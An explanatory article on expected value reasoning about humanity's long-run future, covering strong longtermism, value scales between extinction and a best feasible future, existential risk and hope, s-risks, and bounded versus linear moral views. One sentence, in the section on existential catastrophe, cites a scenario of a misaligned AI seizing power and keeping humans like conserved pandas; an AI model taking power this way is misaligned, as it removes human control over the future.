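# Expected value reasoning about humanity's long-run future

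## What expected value reasoning about the long-run future is

Expected value reasoning is a way of comparing actions whose results are uncertain. To find an action's expected value, one assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. Insurers and health economists use this method for ordinary decisions. Since the 1980s, some philosophers have applied it to the whole future of humanity: whether the species survives the coming century, how long it lasts after that, how well or badly things go, and what people alive now can do about it. Much of the recent work came from two research groups in Oxford, the Global Priorities Institute and Forethought.

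A prospect is a set of possible outcomes together with the probability of each. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, ... and probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., the expected value of the prospect is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + ...

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a very good future, worth 1,000 units, and a 50% chance of extinction, worth 0. The expected value is 500. A foundation can now make one of two grants. The first relieves some suffering today and is worth 1 unit whatever happens later, so it raises the expected value to 501. The second does nothing for anyone today but raises the chance of the very good future from 50% to 51%, which raises the expected value to 510. In ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, the second grant makes no difference, because humanity would have survived or died out anyway. It still adds ten times as much expected value as the first, because in the remaining case it replaces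 extinction with a future worth 1,000 units.

The larger an outcome is, the smaller the change in its probability needs to be to produce the same expected value. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) gives an example in which a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to live. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be equivalent, in expected value, to saving a million lives.

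### Measuring value by gambles

The figure of 1,000 in the example was arbitrary. No instrument measures how good a future is, and it is unclear at first what calling one future "twice as good" as another could mean. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define the phrase in terms of gambles. They assign extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

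Every other future gets its value from a comparison with a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction, and 0.9 if those chances are 90% and 10%. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future is worth −1 if an even chance of it or a best feasible future is exactly as good as certain extinction.

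Which outcomes we assign 0 and 1 is a convention, like using the freezing and boiling points of water to mark a thermometer, but the ratios between differences in value don't depend on that choice. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.9 to 1.

The scale can have uncomfortable implications. Someone who gives a value of 0.1 to a free, happy and abundant society that never leaves the solar system must think that an 11% chance of a best feasible future, with an 89% chance of extinction, would be better for humanity than having that society for certain. Someone who thinks having the society for certain is better than a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction must value it above 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that many wonderful-sounding futures do score low, but they admit that this is not intuitively obvious under this definition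 of value.

The method works only if a moral view ranks prospects in a sufficiently orderly way. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what that takes. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
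- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

If a ranking meets all four, we can assign each outcome a number so that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected value. Continuity matters most for the definition above because it guarantees that some gamble matches each future between the two fixed points. A person who thinks that no improvement to an already good future could justify any added chance of extinction, however small, rejects continuity, so the scale cannot represent that person's view. It also cannot represent views on which some prospects are incomparable, which Moorhouse and MacAskill leave aside.

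If the values assigned to futures are derived from preferences between gambles, they already reflect caution about risk. A cautious person gives a higher value to the sure future, and the ranking by expected value then follows from the axioms. If value is instead defined independently of gambles, for example as the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, it is a further, disputed claim that the prospect with more expected wellbeing is better.

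### Why the far future dominates the sum

The reasoning described so far does not favour the distant future over the next decade, but Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* lists three premises that together imply the distant future matters more.

Impartiality is the claim that the value of a life does not depend in itself on when or where it is lived. A happy life a million years from now counts for as much as an otherwise identical one today. This premise rules out discounting future welfare merely because it is in the future. Ruling this out makes a large difference, because at a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years away would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a present one.

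Additivity is the claim that one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if it contains at least as great a sum of the value within individual lives. Twice as many equally good lives have twice as much value, and the total has no upper limit, as it would on a bounded view of value. Additivity is compatible with different views about how much value each life contains, such as counting only the wellbeing above some critical level or giving extra weight to the worse off.

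The last premise is risk neutrality, under which the best prospect is the one with the highest expected total value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives is then exactly as good as saving one life for certain.

Given these premises, the size of the future decides almost everything, if present actions can affect it at all. Greaves and MacAskill show that a small chance of a much larger future can outweigh a large chance of no future people. Becoming 50% confident that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects 10 billion people a century for a million years comes to give a 1% chance to a trillion a century for a hundred million years, the expected number rises a hundredfold. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² expected lives, so how the remaining 99.99% divides among smaller futures hardly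 matters. It is reasonable to object to letting a remote possibility settle the matter, an objection known as fanaticism. Wilkinson has a different concern, that the three premises may leave the expected value of the future undefined.

So far, this reasoning only shows which prospects are better, and a further argument is needed to show what anyone may or ought to do. Wilkinson notes that a person can accept the three premises and still reject consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its results. For example, a 60% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 0.6, which is higher than that of a sure future worth 0.5. Someone may grant that the gamble is the better prospect, and even hope that humanity faces it rather than the sure future, while holding that no government has the right to expose everyone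 on Earth to a 40% risk of death. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, likewise does not claim that people must always maximise the good, at any personal sacrifice and by any means.

### From Parfit to strong longtermism

The modern discussion starts from a comparison near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation could recover from the first war in some centuries, whereas the second would prevent everything that might have followed, possibly for billions of years.

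Nick Bostrom estimated the size of that loss in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) by calculating how many people the stars of the local supercluster of galaxies could support. By this estimate, each second of delay in settling them forgoes about 10¹⁴ potential lives if the settlers are biological humans, and about 10²⁹ if they are minds running on computers. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling the stars sooner. Because the stars will last for billions of years, a delay loses only a small fraction of the potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom later turned this conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

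However, a potentially vast future doesn't necessarily make safety work vastly valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that surviving this century adds little expected value if the next is just as dangerous. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of the present century.

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition can't simply be extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can count. The end of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a catastrophe if successors with the same capacity for thought and feeling carry on, whether they evolved or people built them. Other disasters could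 destroy most of humanity's potential but leave survivors. Greaves mentions a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves human beings much as humans conserve giant pandas.

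Greaves also asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of actual or of expected value. If the loss is of actual value, helping a stranger across the road could turn out to have been an existential catastrophe, because it might change which people are later born and so lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. That is an odd way to talk, though Greaves does not think it plainly wrong. Defining the loss by expected value avoids this result, since nobody could have foreseen the connection.

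Greaves and MacAskill gave the most systematic argument for acting on this reasoning. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Their precise version is a claim about value with two parts. In the most important decisions facing people today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future can begin as soon as a hundred years from now. They have in mind decisions about how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career a person should choose.

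"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as its near-term comparison. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper claims that some ways of protecting the far future do many times better than that, but not that bednets do little good. It also argues that when stakes are this high, any plausible non-consequentialist theory will support a parallel conclusion about what people ought to do.

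The published version of their paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited. Three other chapters criticise the move to what people ought to do. In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which covers a few risks and decisions. A reader could accept this form without thinking that the far future should govern most choices. By contrast, Forethought holds that strong longtermism does not depend on risk neutrality, on adding up welfare or on utilitarianism, so rejecting one of Wilkinson's premises does not by itself refute it.

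### The order of work

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation about searching the sky for large asteroids includes nearly every step an expected value argument about the future needs.

The first step is to describe the possible futures. Here the two are early extinction and a long future with, on their main estimate, 10²⁴ lives still to come. The second step is to value each future. They count every life equally and assume that lives are on average well worth living. The third step is to assign probabilities. The chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million, and they assume a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity.

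The next step is to estimate what the action changes and for how long. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes that finding a threatening asteroid in advance would let people cut the risk of extinction by a twentieth, and that finding the remaining large ones would cost up to $1.2 billion. The duration is easy to estimate here because extinction is permanent. Multiplying the three probabilities and dividing by the cost gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, each $100 would save about 300,000 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets.

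The next step is to test the result against other assumptions. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives instead, because humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, the same $100 saves 0.00003 lives, far fewer than it would if spent on bednets. The last step is to choose. Here the choice depends on which estimate of the size of the future the person choosing can defend, and on any duties to people alive now that the calculation leaves out.

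## Describing the range of futures, from the worst to the best

The asteroid calculation needed only two futures, early extinction and a long future of average quality. Most questions about the long run need more, because a long future could be wonderful, disappointing or horrific. The simplest way to leave nothing out is to divide the value scale itself into ranges. Extinction is worth 0 on that scale and a best feasible future is worth 1, so any future with a place on the scale belongs to one of these classes:

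| Class | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than extinction | Below 0 | Vast numbers of sentient beings suffer, with little happiness to make up for it |
| Extinction | 0 | Everyone dies painlessly tomorrow, and no morally valuable successor takes humanity's place |
| Survival with near-zero value | 0 or slightly more | Civilisation collapses for good, leaving a small population at subsistence level |
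| Mediocre survival | Up to 0.5 | People use a fifth of the resources within reach as well as they would in a best feasible future, and waste the rest |
| Mostly great | 0.5 to 0.9 | They use two-thirds that well |
| Near-best | 0.9 or more | They use 95% that well |

The last three examples assume that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, which is not true on every moral view. The thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9 come from Moorhouse and MacAskill, whose definition of mostly-great futures also covers near-best ones. No standard figure separates near-zero from mediocre survival, so anyone who uses the classes has to pick one.

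These thresholds are all conventions. Equal steps on the scale are worth the same wherever they fall, so someone who counted only the futures that pass 0.5 would miss an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2.

The classes apply to whole histories, not to the state of the world at one moment. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in unrelieved torture. The sadist then dies, and life goes back to normal after 2200. With enough victims, that history is worse than extinction, even though its last million years are fine. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. That history ends in extinction, but most of the loss comes when the regime takes permanent control.

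### The lower end of the scale

Research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, covers the worst futures. LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* defines that scale as vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) cites a definition that compares the suffering with the amount we should expect in the future anyway. If we already expect enormous suffering, an event that increases it by a thousandth might meet the first definition but not the second.

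*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks come from activities that are otherwise desirable, agential ones from agents who cause suffering on purpose, and natural ones from natural processes. An incidental s-risk might arise if computer simulations became complex enough to contain sentient individuals. *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst* (Rozas, 2023) notes that experiments on astronomical numbers of artificial sentient beings could be very cheap and profitable.

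A future with astronomical suffering does not necessarily have negative value, because it may also contain far more happiness, which on some moral views compensates for the suffering. Writers classify the risks of such futures (s-risks) differently. LessWrong counts them as existential risks, because they threaten to curtail humanity's potential permanently and drastically. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, counts them under the quality of the future given survival. Combining estimates based on the two classifications therefore risks counting the same scenario twice.

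Even extinction, which looks like the easiest class to define, needs a careful definition. In the forum discussion of MacAskill and finm (2025), *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the commenter OscarD pointed out that a violent, painful extinction would be worth less than 0, while a gentle decline over a billion pleasant years would be worth more. MacAskill agreed that the definition should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would need a very specific description.

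Survival with near-zero value can come about without violence or tyranny. One of Greaves's examples is extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. The people who remain might live well, but much of the future's value would be lost because there would be so few of them.

### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that most people would be delighted with, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and artificial beings suffer very little. This society stays within the solar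 system.

Common-sense utopia has no row in the table because its value depends on the moral view. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give it 0.8, most of the value of a great future, on two bounded views, which put a ceiling on total value. On an unbounded view, they give it 0.0001, which is close to the value of extinction.

The label "near-zero" is misleading. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future worth 0.00001 as barren or hollow. The joy, freedom and discovery in such a future would be real, and could far exceed all the good that humanity has achieved so far. A low score means only that a best feasible future would be enormously better.

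### Why the top of the scale is a feasible future

If the best possible future had the value 1, every realistic future might score close to 0, and the classes would no longer separate them. This is because almost anything is possible. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. The best possible future could include any number of similarly improbable events. If value has no upper limit, there may not be a best possible future at all.

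A best feasible future sits at the 99.99th percentile, so humanity has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing at least that well. Moorhouse and MacAskill define that chance by the probabilities of an imaginary observer who knows much more than we do but still can't predict chaotic processes. If each reader used their own current estimates instead, nobody could later discover that they had been wrong about how good a best feasible future is. The standard also stays fixed as events unfold, because otherwise an action that improved every possible future would raise the standard too, and scores might not improve.

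The choice of percentile matters if the very best futures are extraordinarily good. OscarD asked whether anything important happens in the top 0.01% of futures. If most of the expected value lay there, some futures would score far above 1, and a future scoring 1 might be a disappointment.

### Existential hope

The classes describe how the future might turn out. Particular events make some classes more likely and others less likely, sometimes by a large amount.

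Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They prefer this to a definition that requires the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, because an event can greatly reduce that potential without eliminating it. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. Calling the takeover a catastrophe would conflict with the permanence requirement if humanity later escaped, but not calling it one would leave us without a word for the event we should try to prevent. By their definition, the takeover is a catastrophe whether or not humanity escapes, because most of the expected value is lost when it happens. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe.

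An escape would restore most of the expected value that the takeover had destroyed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, meaning one that leaves much more expected value after it than before. They borrow "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future.

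Greaves asks how different existential risk and existential hope are in practice. Suppose the future will be worth 0.8 if the great powers make a lasting peace, and 0.1 if they don't. With even odds, its expected value is 0.45. Peace would add 0.35 and the failure of peace would subtract 0.35, so any work that makes peace more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The two ideas differ more when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If peace is already 99% likely, achieving it adds only 0.007, whereas failing to achieve it would subtract about 0.69. If peace is only 1% likely, achieving it would add about 0.69 and failing would subtract only 0.007, so we can hope for a eucatastrophe but have little left to lose.

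People have since used the term "eucatastrophe" more loosely. Skoglund and elteerkers (2023), in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, report that the Foresight Institute, a non-profit where one of the two works, lists cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as possible eucatastrophes. Under Cotton-Barratt's much stricter standard, even automating all the labour needed to give everyone a comfortable life would not clearly qualify, because its effect on long-term expected value is uncertain.

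### How a contented society could lose most of its value

War or tyranny could obviously spoil the future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are more interested in flaws that could remain in a rich, peaceful society where people get most of what they want for themselves. Several of their cases concern questions philosophers have not settled.

One question is how to treat digital beings, which may come to far outnumber biological ones. If people own them like any other software, they may be far worse off than they could have been. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work. If death is bad in itself, shutting them down could do harm on an enormous scale. But giving them full political rights is also risky, because they could multiply quickly, become the majority of voters and end up controlling society. That would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance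 to human values.

How good a future is also depends on the nature of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only conscious experience matters. Objective list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference theorists think wellbeing is getting what one wants. They rarely disagree about how to help people now, since money, health and education usually help on all three theories. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the theories. It might fill the galaxy with beings that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. A hedonist could consider that future close to ideal, while an objective list theorist could consider it nearly worthless. If hedonism is true, a galaxy of friendship, striving and achievement might be far worse than what the civilisation could have created.

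Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, can produce even sharper reversals. Suppose the same resources can support either 1,000 lives with a wellbeing of 10 each or 100,000 lives with a wellbeing of 1 each. The total view adds up all wellbeing, so the small population is worth 10,000 and the large one 100,000. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each life's wellbeing before adding. With a threshold of 2, the small population is worth 8,000 and the large one −100,000. A happy life can also fall below the threshold because it is short. If a digital being enjoys its task for an hour and then shuts down, its life may contain too little wellbeing to count as a gain on a critical-level view.

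The allocation of resources in space could be hard to reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first wave of settlers may capture nearly everything humanity can ever reach, and that settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. A first-come, first-served rule could leave most of the universe to a handful of people. Equal shares with little trade would give vast resources to people who have no use for them or who would use them for harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space untouched. If a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock, that would lose nearly all the value the future could have.

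Their list continues with other possible errors. A society might tolerate too much suffering for the sake of autonomy, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill the universe with identical lives when variety matters. It might fix its values permanently before thinking them through. It might also use up resources too quickly because it discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a society in 2100 would gladly gain one unit of value the next year in exchange for losing half a unit in every year from 2250 until a million years had passed. Without discounting, that trade loses about 500,000 units. (Moorhouse and MacAskill use a rate of 2%, at which the society would narrowly refuse.)

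In most of these cases, no option is safe on every reasonable view. For example, a cautious society can't avoid making a decision about digital rights, because refusing to grant them is also a decision.

To show that serious, unnoticed flaws are common, Moorhouse and MacAskill turn to the past and present. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank. Often even the victims did not see that these arrangements were wrong. Today, many moral views find a catastrophe in the world, though not the same one:

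- Most religions hold that the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none.
- Moral conservatives point to sex outside marriage and falling birth rates.
- Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides.
- Cosmopolitans, who give foreigners and compatriots equal weight, see millions of children die of preventable diseases.
- Environmentalists see the destruction of species and ecosystems.
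- Socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals every year may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

None of these views implies that extinction would be better than the present world, and the list does not prove that the future will be as flawed as the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the optimist's position to that of someone with chronic pain whose life is otherwise excellent. That life may be going badly now, but a single cure could make it close to ideal. Greater wealth might similarly end preventable disease and much inequality. It would not resolve questions such as whether short digital lives make the world better, which the optimist still needs to answer. The disagreement among the views is also a reason for concern, because a future that completely satisfied one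 of them could be catastrophic according to another.

### Value as a product of factors

If a future's value is the product of several factors, one bad feature can ruin a future that is good in every other way. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. A world of happy, free people might therefore be far from ideal if they were all clones of one another, as might a world of varied, happy beings if someone had engineered them to be servants.

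Moorhouse and MacAskill build a toy model on this idea. The value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value is 0.5^N. With five factors, the average is about 0.03, three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and half score below 0.01. The best feasible future in this example is set at the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48. A future counts as mostly great if it reaches half of that, 0.24, and only about 1.6% do. Under the usual standard of the 99.99th percentile, about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

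These results depend heavily on multiplying the factors. If the value of the future were the average of the same five factors, about 69% of futures would be mostly great by the 99.9th-percentile standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with analogies. Wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied together, and severe depression can make a person miserable even if their life is otherwise going well. But wealth is a poor guide to moral value, and depression might cause misery by lowering several factors at once. The analogies make the model plausible for some goods but don't show that it fits the future as a whole.

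The factors may not be independent either. A society that reasons well about wellbeing would probably also reason well about digital minds. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great, even though no factor had improved on average. Moorhouse (posting as finm) made the general point in the forum discussion of the summary that stronger correlation between factors can greatly raise the value of the future.

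In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned what the model implies for action. If value depends on many factors, improving one still leaves the others wrong. Going from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth multiplies the value of the future by ten but achieves very little. Shulman thought it far more valuable to protect a future in which wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would get most things right. MacAskill replied that much depends on the number of factors. Perfecting one factor doubles the average value regardless of the number, but with five factors the average rises from about 0.03 to 0.06, and with a hundred it stays below 10⁻²⁹.

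A more basic objection is that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result. The value scale allows for futures worse than extinction, but the model leaves them out, so survival in the model is never worse than extinction.

It makes more sense to let only one factor change sign. Letting every factor run from −1 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and a cruel, unfree world could score as well as a kind, free one. Suppose the average quality of life can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, while the other four factors stay positive. Half of all futures are then worse than extinction, and the average is 0. The other factors now magnify harm as well as good, so a miserable civilisation that is twice as large or lasts twice as long does twice as much harm.

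Alternatively, we can keep the five positive factors and subtract a separate amount for suffering and other bad things. Since the average product is only about 0.03, an average subtraction of 0.04 is enough to make the average future worse than extinction. A smaller subtraction would be enough if the good parts of the future were more fragile.

### How imagination misleads

People judge large numbers badly. Surveys find that the amount they will pay to support a charitable project often hardly depends on how many it helps. A galaxy full of flourishing societies could be billions of times more valuable than one confined to the solar system, but people picture the two in much the same way. The inhabitants of the smaller society might not notice a loss either, since the existence of more people elsewhere wouldn't improve their own lives. This does not prove that the larger future is that much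 better, because someone may think carefully about scale and still conclude that extra people add less and less value.

People often believe that one change would make their lives nearly perfect, but once they have it they want more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the same is true of visions of the future, where each improvement looks like the last big one until we get used to it. They take this as a reason to think that a mostly-great future is further off than it seems. But the later dissatisfaction may be the mistake, in which case such a future could be closer than they suggest. A society can also be content and still fall far short of a mostly-great future, especially if people can engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be satisfied with very little.

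Aiming for one appealing picture of the future is also risky. Among the reasons Skoglund and elteerkers give for caution about positive visions is that attempts to build ideal societies have sometimes caused great suffering. They also describe two ideas that show why any one picture is likely to be wrong. Joseph Carlsmith worries that most imagined utopias are too small, and that the best futures may be beyond our ability to imagine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "weirdtopia" is a good future so strange that people today might not be able to tell it from a dystopia. MacAskill thinks we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and aim instead for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could find its way to them.

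## Measuring how good or bad each future would be

Common-sense utopia can score 0.8 or 0.0001, depending on the moral view. People who give it these scores may agree completely about what life there would be like. Their scores differ mostly because they disagree about how much more value humanity could create with more resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how likely a mostly-great future is, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view of what makes a future good "fussy" if it implies that such futures are rare, say less than 1% likely, and "easygoing" if it implies that they are common. They conclude that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

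### Linear views

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, so two equally good galaxies are worth twice as much as one. The total view of population ethics is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Anyone who accepts this must think that a one-in-ten-billion chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the ideal Milky Way civilisation.

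That is hard to believe, but linear views are separable, and this property is hard to give up. Separability means that when we compare two options, we can ignore everything they leave unchanged. For example, how happy the ancient Egyptians were has no bearing on which future we should prefer. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some technical conditions, only critical-level views are separable. The total view is the critical-level view with a threshold of zero.

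Value could also grow faster than resources, or more slowly but without limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill set both possibilities aside. If value grew faster than resources, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. If it grew more slowly but without limit, we would lose separability and still have to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a guaranteed very good outcome.

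Another way to limit the influence of large numbers is to stop adding up welfare. On the average view, a population is as good as the average welfare of its members. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1 each. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better once there are about seven billion of them. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because no number of new people at 1.5 can raise the average above 1.5.

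The result changes if the world also contains many beings whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ animals with an average welfare of 0. Raising the ten billion people to 2 brings the overall average to about 0.00002. Creating a trillion people at 1.5 brings it to about 0.0015, which is 75 times as high. In general, adding n lives with welfare w to a background population of N lives with average welfare a changes the average by n(w − a)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, this is nearly n(w − a)/N, so the gain grows in proportion to the number of lives added. The average view then ranks options almost exactly as a critical-level view with threshold a would.

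Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other views that don't simply add up value. They argue that the real background population, which includes all the animals that have ever lived, is much larger than the present human population. If so, large numbers matter even to people who reject adding up value, though not always in favour of more people. If the background average were 1.6, each new life at 1.5 would make the world worse.

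### Bounded views

The simplest bounded view adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a curve to the sum:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + ... + vₙ)

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are each individual's wellbeing, and f always increases but never exceeds an upper limit. One reason for the limit is to avoid fanaticism. Another is the intuition that common-sense utopia already has a large share of the value any future could have.

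On the curve f(x) = x/(x + 1), with x measured in common-sense utopias, one utopia is worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and no number is worth more than 1. The tenth utopia adds very little, so a civilisation that settles only a few stars loses almost nothing by not expanding further.

However, this holds only if the rest of the universe is nearly empty. The formula adds up everyone's wellbeing, including that of any distant civilisations, and the whole universe may be far larger than the part we can observe. Suppose other civilisations already have the equivalent of 10³⁰ common-sense utopias. Humanity can reach about 10²² stars, so even if it builds a utopia around every one, it moves along a minute stretch of the curve. Over so short a stretch the curve is practically straight, and the last utopia adds as much as the first to within two parts in a hundred million. A bound on the value of the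 whole universe therefore gives almost the same scores as a linear view. (This assumes that wellbeing elsewhere has a very large positive sum. If happiness and suffering elsewhere nearly cancelled out, humanity could be back on the part of the curve that bends.)

To get a different result, we have to apply the bound to the difference humanity makes to the universe and leave everyone else out of the sum. The table compares the two approaches. We assume that a common-sense utopia is the best use of a star, and we rescale each column so that the last row is worth 1.

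| Where humanity builds common-sense utopias | Linear view, or a bound on the whole universe | Bound on humanity's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Around one star | 10⁻²² | 0.5 |
| Around ten stars | 10⁻²¹ | 0.91 |
| Throughout one average galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Almost 1 |
| Around every reachable star | 1 | 1 |

Each kind of bound has a serious problem. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, the right choice on Earth can depend on facts about distant civilisations. Suppose we can have one common-sense utopia for certain, or a 40% chance of ten and otherwise nothing. In an empty universe the certain utopia is better, with a value of 0.5 compared with an expected value of 0.36 for the gamble. In a universe already full of flourishing civilisations the gamble is better, because each extra utopia adds almost the same value and the gamble produces four on average. Discovering those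 civilisations would therefore reverse the choice, even if they will never meet us. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this dependence absurd.

Bounding only humanity's contribution avoids that problem but conflicts with stochastic dominance, a principle that seems obvious. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

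Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with even odds. Option A adds 10 units either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Option B adds 21 units if the rest of the universe contains 0, and 1 unit if it contains 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11. Option B is better, since an even chance of 11 or 21 dominates an even chance of 10 or 20. Now suppose we value only humanity's contribution, using the bounded curve d/(d + 10), where d is the number of units added. Option A scores 0.5, and option B scores either 0.68 or 0.09, which averages 0.38. We would then have to choose A, even though B gives the universe better prospects.

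The bound also has to be set at the right level. If it is too high, humanity can't get near it and value is practically linear again. If it is too low, we may already be close to it, and protecting the long-run future would gain little.

### Adding goods and bads together or separately

A bounded view also needs a rule for futures that contain both flourishing and suffering. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the result. Separate aggregation applies one curve to the goods and another to the bads, then combines the two values.

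Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads, to a pure future, with 5 units of goods and no bads. In this example, x units of goods are worth x/(x + 3), and x units of bads are worth −x/(x + 3). Under joint aggregation, the mixed future's net 9 units are worth 0.75, and the pure future is worth 0.63. Under separate aggregation, the mixed future is worth 0.77 − 0.25 = 0.52, while the pure future is still worth 0.63. The ranking reverses because extra goods add little when there are already many, while the first unit of bads counts almost in full.

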